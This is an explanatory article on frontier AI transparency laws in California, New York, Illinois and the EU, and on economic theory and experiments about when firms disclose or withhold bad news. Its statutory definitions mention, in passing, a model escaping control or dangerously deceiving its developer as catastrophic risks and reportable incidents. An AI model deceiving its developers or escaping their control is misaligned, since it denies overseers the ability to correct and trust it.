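# Minimum disclosure rules and strategic silence in frontier AI transparency laws

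## What frontier AI developers must publish or report

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until recently, these companies decided for themselves what to tell the public about the dangers of their models. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required them to publish certain safety documents and report some accidents to the state. The European Union has imposed overlapping duties, and laws modeled on SB 53 will take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

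Laws like these set a minimum. A company may publish only what the law requires, but some publish far more. Several of Anthropic's reports on new models, for example, have run to well over a hundred pages. Economists have studied this choice for decades in other industries, mostly by looking at what firms tell their investors. They have found that a disclosure rule can lead firms to volunteer more information or less, depending largely on what they have to publish anyway and what they stand to lose by adding more.

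### The documents and who reads them

A *system card* is a developer's report on what a released model can do, which tests the developer ran, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. "Model card" is the older name, and often means a shorter document. A *frontier AI framework* describes a developer's general procedures for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as which test result would make it hold back a release. SB 53 added the *transparency report*, which a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model. This report can be part of a system card. An *incident report* informs an authority of something that has already gone wrong, and the public normally doesn't see it.

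Regulators check these documents for compliance and early signs of danger. Business customers want to know whether a model is safe to build on, and investors want to know whether the company is likely to be sued. Outside researchers try to reproduce the tests or find flaws in them. Rivals look for hints about methods and weaknesses, and people who want to misuse the model can do the same. Because a public document reaches all these groups, a paragraph on how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack may reassure a regulator that the developer is testing for such risks, but it may also worry a customer and help an attacker. A confidential filing avoids this problem but informs only the authority.

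### From custom to law

The practice of publishing information about models began among researchers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a short standard form for describing a trained model. They worried mainly that models work worse for some groups of people than for others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, devoted much more space to severe dangers, such as help with weapons. That July, seven companies promised the White House that they would publicly report what their significant new models could and could not do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a frontier AI framework, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

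Governments then sought the same from the whole industry. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. They also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where openness would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The commitments were not enforceable. Many signatories published a framework by the deadline or soon after, but some did not. Companies were also inconsistent in publishing system cards. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

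California's legislature first tried to go further than disclosure, passing SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened an expert working group, which delivered its final report in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, and calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

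Lawmakers negotiated down SB 53's disclosure requirements and penalties before the bill became law. Another committee analysis from the California Legislature lists the amendments. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false or misleading statements that a developer had made reasonably and in good faith. They also moved risk assessments of models in internal use from public documents to a confidential filing with a state office.

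### What SB 53 requires

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on a training-compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

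Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow when a model crosses one, review before release, and the use of outside assessors. The framework must also cover security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), internal governance, incident response, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no standard for a good approach. The developer must then comply with its own framework.

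The transparency report is due at or before the release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer, large or small, must include:

- the address of its website
- a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

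Almost nothing on this list concerns danger. A start-up with revenues under $500 million that had trained a frontier model on outside investment could meet the whole requirement in half a page.

A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under its own framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. "Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Bias, invasions of privacy and harm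 to a user's mental health mostly fall outside the definition, however well the developer has measured them.

"Summaries" is probably the most important word in the list. The statute does not define it, set a minimum length, or require developers to name each test, give scores or describe methods. A developer that already publishes a long system card satisfies the rule, and one that publishes a page of conclusions could at least argue that it does too.

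Two other kinds of document go only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident (roughly, a death, injury or catastrophe involving the model, or the model dangerously deceiving its developer) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, starting in January 2027.

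Developers may black out parts of what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. On a plain reading, though, the rule applies only to material cut from a document, so it does not require developers to disclose that they left a test result out of the summary from the start.

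The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), on a bill-tracking site, includes the penalty clause. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers also have publication and reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

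### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the act's 2025 operative text and replaced it with text that follows SB 53 nearly word for word, including the seven basic items and the four summaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster published a guide to the change, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

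Some of the remaining differences, though small in wording, raise the minimum in New York. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, list their main owners and pay for the office's running costs. That office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the minimum can rise without a new statute. California's law has no equivalent power for its transparency reports. It does include a sentence, absent from New York's law, saying that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice.

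The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It has the same definitions and lists as the earlier two, but also requires large developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), which treats the three laws as an intentionally coordinated set.

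The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration begins that day, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, which suggests that it applies from 2027. However, a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028, so one can also read the reporting duty as starting then, along with the framework and audit duties. The difference has little practical effect on a company that already publishes the same report for California.

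Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common state-level model emerging from the three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same convergence on published safety frameworks. All three states with laws accept a system card as the transparency report, so a developer can use one document in all of them.

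### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, most of the required information goes to a regulator. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, give information to the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The Commission's power to fine providers dates from 2 August 2026.

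The Act gives little detail about what an evaluation report should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

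Signatories of that chapter send the AI Office a framework and, for each model, a report far more specific than an American summary. The report contains the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable and its evaluation results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories publish summarised versions of the two documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. On paper, the European regulator learns much more than the Californian one, but a member of the public might learn less from the European rules than from SB 53.

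| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) |
| Framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | To AI Office; public summary where necessary |
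| Report on a new model | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | To AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Internal-use risk summaries | State only | State only | State only | No separate filing |
| Incident reports | State only, 15 days | State only, 72 hours | State only, 72 hours | Authorities only, 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

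### Federal proposals to override the state laws

Congress could replace the American rules in this table. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard if the state designates one. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead.

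Other proposals to override state law often exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* argues that SB 53 would be unlikely to qualify because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies. The New York and Illinois acts do the same, so they would presumably not qualify either.

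Senate negotiators went further than the House pair. Their September draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. After the elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive, with a federal standard still possible. For now, a developer with a release due in early 2027 has to plan for the state laws.

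### The legal minimum, and what lies above it

The *legal minimum* is the least that a company can publish or report and still comply with a disclosure law. *Voluntary disclosure* is true information that a company releases beyond that minimum. *Strategic silence* is lawfully withholding information because releasing it would harm the company.

Suppose a large developer preparing to release a model has run five tests for dangerous capabilities under its framework. Four went well, but in the fifth the model completed 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the framework requires extra safeguards at 50%. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results. The developer could write two paragraphs stating that it tested for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, that the model stayed below every threshold, and that an outside evaluator took part in one of the tests. That is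 probably close to the legal minimum, though the exact minimum is unclear because "summary" is undefined. If the developer also published the methods and scores for all five tests, the additional information would be voluntary disclosure. Withholding the 40% score because it might alarm large customers would be strategic silence.

Each part of the definition excludes a different case. A developer that never ran the hacking test has no result to withhold, so its silence is not strategic, though it may deserve criticism for not testing. A developer that described the result as "far below" the threshold would be making a misleading statement, which SB 53 prohibits. If an editor cut the score to save space, the omission was innocent. Customers and regulators have to interpret the missing score, but they can find it very hard to tell these cases apart, because the same two paragraphs would be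 accurate whether the model had completed 4% of the tasks or 40%.

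## Why silence should reveal bad news, and when it does not

A customer who reads those two paragraphs can still learn something from the missing score. If the model had completed only 4% of the hacking tasks, the developer would have wanted everyone to know and could have said so in one line, so the score was probably higher. Under certain conditions, this reasoning leads every company to disclose, because readers assume the worst of those that do not. Economists call this *unraveling*. The conditions rarely all hold, and the ways they fail explain much of what companies keep to themselves.

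### The argument, step by step

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

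In the AI version of the apple example, every developer puts its model through the same test. Scores run from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), and all scores are equally likely. Each developer knows its own score and wants readers to believe it is high. It can publish the score or say nothing. The *value of silence* is the score readers expect, on average, from a developer that says nothing.

1. Readers begin by treating a silent developer as average, so the value of silence is 50. Every developer with a score above 50 does better by publishing.
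2. Only developers with scores from 0 to 50 are still silent. Their average is 25, so the value of silence falls to 25, and the developers between 25 and 50 now publish too.
3. The silent group shrinks to scores from 0 to 25, with an average of 12.5, and everyone above 12.5 publishes.
4. Each further round halves the value of silence, which falls towards zero. Only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, and its silence gives the score away.

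Readers who foresee these rounds can assume from the start that a silent developer's score is zero. Let x be a developer's score and P the score readers assign to a silent developer. Then P = E(x | x < P), the average of all scores below P. When all scores are equally likely, that average is P/2, so P must be zero. Other distributions usually give the same result, because the best score in the silent group is always above the group's average, which gives that developer a reason to disclose.

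Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but not misreport them, and the buyer decides how much to buy. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course, the buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

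Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. He deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist that never sells to the same customer twice, so it has a strong incentive to mislead and no competitor to expose it. Even this seller discloses if lying is illegal, so requiring disclosure adds nothing in this setting. If frontier AI met the same conditions, California could have kept SB 53's ban on false statements and dropped the transparency report.

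### What the argument takes for granted

For silence to reveal bad news, publishing has to cost the company nothing, and readers have to be able to check what it publishes. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to test. When buyers can't check quality, a seller can instead guarantee the product against a failure they can see, and buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. Safety scores are harder to verify than the diamond's weight but easier than the doctor's claim. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they usually can't repeat a test that the developer ran with the safeguards switched off.

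Readers also have to know that the company has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a demanding condition, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers must also be sceptical enough to work out what silence implies, which people in experiments often fail to do.

The last condition is that readers agree on what counts as good news. They may disagree about a high score on a hacking test, which alarms a regulator but may attract a customer who wants to find the holes in its own software. Suppose a developer cares equally about two audiences, and one values each extra point exactly as much as the other dislikes it. Any gain with one audience from publishing the score is then offset by an equal loss with the other. No score is the worst for both, so readers have no obvious worst case to assume when the developer is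 silent, and even a trivial cost of publishing is enough to keep it silent.

### When publishing has a cost

A *disclosure cost* is any loss caused by the act of disclosing, such as lawsuits or help to rivals or attackers. The economists Boyan Jovanovic, in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, added a fixed disclosure cost to the argument and found that firms with good enough news still disclose, but the rest stay silent.

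If the cost of publishing is 20 points, a developer that publishes a score of 70 ends up no better off than if readers had believed its score was 50. So when readers assume that a silent developer scored 50, only developers above 70 now publish. The remaining scores average 35, so developers above 55 publish too. The average then falls to 27.5, and developers above 47.5 publish. The cutoff keeps falling by smaller amounts and levels off above zero.

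A developer publishes when x − 20 is at least P, which means x is at least P + 20. The silent developers therefore have scores between 0 and P + 20, with an average of (P + 20)/2. Readers' beliefs are correct when this average equals P, which gives P = 20. Developers with scores below 40 therefore stay silent, and a developer with a score of exactly 40 gets 20 whether it publishes or stays silent.

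Readers correctly estimate the silent group's average score, but they can't tell a 5 from a 38. The developer with 38 would like to separate itself from the others, but publishing would cost it 20 points and gain it only 18. When all scores are equally likely, readers value a silent developer at the cost of publishing, and developers scoring below twice that cost stay silent. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes Verrecchia's more general finding that a higher fixed cost raises the score a company needs before it will disclose. The same summary reports Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers that threshold, because withholding it hurts the company more.

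Developers as a group don't gain from publishing. In the example, 60% of them lose 20 points each by publishing, an average of 12 points across all developers, yet readers' beliefs still average 50, the same as if nobody published. A developer that did not yet know its score would therefore prefer that no company publish, but it would still publish once it learned that its score was good.

### When the company may have nothing to disclose

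Costs can't explain why companies withhold information that would be useless to a rival or a litigant. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined this puzzle for facts such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move a firm's share price without changing its future earnings. The article's best-known explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed this idea, usually called *uncertain endowment*, in 1988.

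Go back to free disclosure, but suppose that 20% of developers have no test result and can't prove that they have none. Out of 1,000 developers, 200 have no result, and the best guess about each of them is 50. The other 800 have results spread evenly over the scale, 8 to a point. Suppose those with scores below 31 keep quiet. That makes 8 × 31 = 248 developers with an average of 15.5. The average of the whole silent group is then

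(200 × 50 + 248 × 15.5) / 448 ≈ 31.

So readers value silence at about 31, which is also the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The two values match at no other threshold. If half of the developers have no result, the threshold rises to about 41. The silent group then includes the 500 developers without a result and about 207 with scores below 41.4, whose average is 20.7. The average for the whole group is (500 × 50 + 207 × 20.7) / 707, or about 41.4.

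For any share p of developers with no result, the value of silence in this example is 100 × √p / (1 + √p). Because of the square root, even a small share has a large effect. If just 1% of developers have no result, those with scores below about 9 can hide among them. The companies that have nothing to report are worse off as a result, since readers in the 20% case value them at 31 when they deserve 50.

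A reader may also know that a company has evidence without knowing how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) studies hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they take outside money. Investors can't see when the private period began, so a manager can cut early losses from even a long record. Unraveling fails here too, though not completely. Managers still show some early losses they could have cut, because an empty record would look even worse.

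A developer that has run forty safety tests and describes twelve is in much the same position as such a fund, except that it can omit results from anywhere in the record. Milgrom considered a related case in which the buyer knows how many results exist but has time to absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. This keeps the buyer from being misled about the average, but it doesn't reveal the missing results.

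### One equation for both cases

The two explanations long looked like rivals. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that both are special cases of one equation:

P = E(x | x < P + c)

The only addition to the earlier equation is c, a disclosure cost that may differ between companies and that readers can't observe. The value of silence, P, is still the average score of the companies that prefer silence, and a company prefers silence when its score is below P + c. If c is always zero, the result is unraveling. If c is always 20, P is 20, as above. The equation also covers uncertain endowment, because a company with no result is in the same position as one with an infinite disclosure cost. Setting c to zero for 80% of companies and to infinity for the other 20% gives a P of 31.

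The equation also covers cases in between. Suppose half of the developers can publish for free and the other half would lose 40 points by publishing, so the average loss is still 20. The value of silence rises from 20 to about 28. Developers that can publish for free do so if they score above 28, while the rest publish only above 68. Overall, 52% publish, down from 60% when every developer would lose 20. One developer may publish a mediocre 30 while another withholds a respectable 65, and each is choosing its better option.

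This matches the behavior of firms better than a single threshold does. With a fixed cost or uncertain endowment, no company publishes news below a certain point, but real firms often do. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their version to 19,060 firm-years of American data on earnings forecasts. They measured each forecast against analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of earnings. The estimated cost of disclosing averaged 1.8 standard deviations, but it varied so widely (with a standard deviation of 4.0) that it would be negative for about a third of firms, meaning that they gain from disclosure itself. The estimate assumes that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news, which may not hold even for earnings. Still, it suggests why some AI companies publish far more than the law requires. A developer that wins customers or recruits by being candid may have a negative cost, in which case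 it will publish bad results as well as good ones.

### Why a cost does not always stop disclosure

A disclosure cost need not lead any company to withhold bad news, though economists have often written as if it must. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive whenever no company's cost is larger than the value of its disclosed news, counting the worst possible news as zero. A fixed cost of 20 fails this test because some developers score below 20, but a cost that shrinks with the score can pass. The table shows the result for three cost patterns on the 0 to 100 scale, each with an average cost of 12.5 points.

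| Cost of publishing | Value of silence | Scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone (12.5 points) | 12.5 | Below 25 |
| Higher for good scores (a quarter of the score) | 0 | None |
| Higher for bad scores (a quarter of the distance to 100) | About 17 | Below about 33 |

In the second row, a developer with a perfect score loses 25 points by publishing, twice the fixed cost in the first row, yet every developer still discloses. Disclosure depends most on how much low-scoring companies lose by publishing. Unfortunately, bad safety results are the ones that lead to lawsuits, so the third row is probably the closest to the truth.

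Whether companies disclose also depends on how the possible outcomes are distributed. When scores are evenly spread, a developer near the bottom gains little by distinguishing itself from the few below it. If it scores 10, those below it that stay silent score 5 on average, so disclosure isn't worth a cost of 6. If most outcomes are ordinary but a few are terrible, with no limit on how terrible, then however bad a company's news is, readers may have something much worse to fear. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, the outcomes worse than any given below-average outcome are always one unit worse on average. A company with below-average news therefore gains a full unit by proving that its news is no worse, and every company discloses if the fixed cost is under one unit. One unit is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not a small cost. AI risk may well have this shape, with many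 harmless models and a rare disaster, though nobody has measured it.

Full disclosure may not happen even when these results show that it is possible. In some settings the equation has several solutions, one with full disclosure and others with silence. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the solution with the least disclosure is the most plausible, because companies that want to stay silent can credibly argue that their silence should be interpreted more favorably.

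### Readers with few choices and readers who misread

The unraveling argument also supposes that readers respond to every small improvement in the news. But many readers face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to sign a contract or open an investigation. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show how this lets a seller benefit from withholding information. Suppose a customer will license a model only if the customer expects its safety score to be at least 75. Every developer above 50 can truthfully say that its score is at least 50. Scores above 50 average 75, so the customer signs. A developer with a score of 90 gains nothing by disclosing the exact number, since it already has the contract. Developers with scores between 50 and 75 get contracts that they would lose if every score were public.

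If the customer can also buy a basic version that earns the seller half as much, then in the seller's best equilibrium, scores between 25 and about 31 get the same message as scores above about 69. Full disclosure remains an equilibrium in all these cases, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. The sentence "the model stayed below every threshold" in a transparency report similarly covers very different results with one message. A reader who would act only on a breach gains little from knowing whether the figure is 4% or 40%, so the developer loses little with that reader by omitting it. A researcher tracking how fast hacking ability is growing, however, needs the number.

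Misreading by investors can instead increase disclosure. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models companies that publish accurately and investors who take in the news with random errors. A company with poor results then has some chance of passing for a better one if it publishes, and none if it stays silent. If the cost of disclosure is below a certain threshold, every company discloses. This happens, for example, when the cost and the typical error each equal one standard deviation of company value. Above the threshold there are two equilibria, one with little disclosure and one with a lot. In the high-disclosure equilibrium, disclosure becomes more common as its cost rises.

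To see why, take an extreme case on the 0 to 100 scale, in which readers can see that a developer has published a report but understand nothing in it. If everyone above 40 publishes, readers value a published report at 70 (the average from 40 to 100) and silence at 20. The gap is 50 points, whatever the threshold. A disclosure cost of 20 therefore deters nobody, and every developer publishes a report from which readers learn nothing. Real readers do better, but long system cards full of unfamiliar benchmarks are probably closer to this case than an apple count is. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that how often companies disclose is a poor guide to how much investors learn. The number of developers with a published system card is a poor measure of transparency for the same reason.

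### What keeps an AI developer silent

Bertomeu and colleagues list competitors, litigation and the expense of verification among the sources of disclosure costs. An AI developer faces all of these and must also consider people who would misuse its model. These frictions don't all lead developers to withhold the same kind of news.

A detailed account of a test can reveal trade secrets, such as how the developer trained the model or how it gets the best performance out of it. Their value to a rival has little to do with how safe the model is, and if anything is higher for a good model. The cost of revealing them is therefore closest to the fixed cost, or even to the cost that rises with the score. Readers should think somewhat less of a developer that leaves out its methods, but the omission is weak evidence of danger.

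**Details useful to attackers.** A description of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would help a criminal more if the method worked well. Publishing is therefore most dangerous when the results are worst, so developers tend to withhold those results. This silence can be good for the public in a way that silence about earnings usually isn't, because much of the harm from publishing would fall on people outside the company. But the danger mostly justifies withholding the method, since a developer can normally say whether its model passed or failed a test, and how badly, without explaining how to repeat the result.

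Publishing a bad test result also creates legal exposure, because after an accident a plaintiff can quote it to argue that the developer knew of the danger. A reassuring result carries far less of this risk. The headline score creates as much legal risk as the details do, whereas the danger from attackers comes mainly from the details. When a developer publishes favorable figures for four tests and only a general statement for the fifth, trade secrets are a poor explanation for the difference, because they would usually apply to all five.

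A developer may report no result because it never ran the test, and outsiders rarely know which tests it ran. Good methods may not exist for a new kind of risk, the release may have come too soon for testing, or a small company may lack the experts. Because these reasons are sometimes genuine, a developer that hides a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. SB 53's redaction rule prevents this only when a developer blacks out a result, since readers then at least learn that the information exists. If the developer leaves the test out entirely, readers still can't tell whether it was run.

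Several of these frictions can apply to a single missing number, and readers can't directly observe any of them. A developer that withholds a result because it fears a lawsuit can let readers assume that it ran no test or that it is protecting the public from attackers. Each additional innocent explanation makes it less fair for readers to hold silence against a company and lets companies conceal more bad results.

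### Why it can pay not to test

The analysis so far has assumed that chance decides which developers have a result. In practice, developers choose which tests to run, and outsiders' uncertainty about who has a result affects that choice. Under full unraveling, outsiders treat a silent company as if it had the worst score, whatever its reason for silence, so it might as well test and publish. When 20% of developers have no result, outsiders treat a silent developer as if it had scored 31. A developer that expects to score below 31 can get that higher rating by not testing.

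However, if the test is free and the developer may hide the result, it does better by testing, because it can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. Suppose a developer thinks its score is equally likely to be 10 or 40. Without a test, it gets 31. If it tests in private, it either publishes a 40 and gets 40, or hides a 10 and gets 31, for an average of 35.5.

The incentive reverses when a result is hard to hide. If the developer must publish whatever it finds, testing gives it 10 or 40, an average of 25, so it does better not to test and take the 31. Even without such a duty, having a result can hurt the developer. An employee may leak it, a court may order the company to hand it over, or the developer's own framework may require expensive safeguards once the score is known. Suppose these risks reduce the value of testing by 5 points. Testing privately is then worth 30.5 on average,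 slightly less than the 31 from not testing. So the incentive not to test is strongest for a developer that already suspects a bad result and doubts that it could keep it secret.

A developer that skips a test because it expects a bad result can hide this only if readers believe that some developers could not easily have run the test. If readers knew that every developer could, they would take a missing test as a sign of bad expectations, and the unraveling argument would apply to the decision to test as it does to the decision to publish. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds a similar effect for results that already exist. Firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether they have received information. A public list of the tests a developer has run, even without scores, would therefore make silence about the results harder to excuse.

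The public is usually worse off when a developer skips a test than when it runs the test and hides the result. A developer that secretly knows its model is good at hacking can still add safeguards, delay the release or warn a regulator in confidence. If it skipped the test, neither it nor anyone else knows about the problem. A rule that requires companies to publish their test results but lets them choose what to test makes bad results harder to hide, but it also gives the companies that most expect bad results a reason not to test.

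## Whether readers treat silence as bad news

The calculations so far assume that readers draw the right conclusions from silence. If readers think too well of silent companies, a company can profit from hiding a bad result even when disclosure is free and everyone knows that it has the result. Economists have tested for this mistake in laboratories, where they can rule out other reasons for silence. They have also looked for it in shops, restaurants and cinemas, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

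### A game with a secret number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reduced disclosure to a two-player game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of a half. Both players know the rules, so the receiver knows that a silent sender has a number and could have reported it for free.

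The receiver earns more by guessing accurately, while the sender earns more when the receiver guesses high. If b is the secret number and a is the guess, the payoffs are:

Receiver: 110 − 20 × |b − a|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20 × (5 − a)^1.4

The sender earns 110 units if the receiver guesses 5, earns 57 if the guess is 3, and loses 29 if the guess is 1. In most sessions, 200 units were worth a dollar. If unraveling were complete, every sender with a number of 2 or higher would report it, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1.

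At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds with randomly drawn partners. The 2018 revision of the working paper gives results for three groups. People in the first group kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. Those in the second group changed roles at random, also without feedback. Those in the third group changed roles at random too, but after every round each player saw the secret number, the guess and their own payoff.

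| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
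| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Overrating of silent senders | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Senders disclosed good news almost every time, as the theory predicts, but in the groups without feedback they hid more than half of the 2s. Receivers in those groups overrated silent senders by about half a point, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The error was similar (0.45 points) among 212 people who played the game at New York University.

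Senders with the worst number, 1, gained most from hiding it. Without feedback, receivers who saw a reported 1 guessed 1.25 or 1.53 on average, depending on the group, so hiding a 1 raised the average guess by between 0.75 and 1 point. Hiding a 2 raised it by only 0.04, because receivers also guessed slightly too high when they saw a reported 2.

### Why receivers were too trusting

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had been doing. Senders knew roughly how receivers responded to silence. Receivers thought about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but the true figure was about 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3, so they assumed there were more 2s and 3s among the silent senders, and fewer 1s, than there really were.

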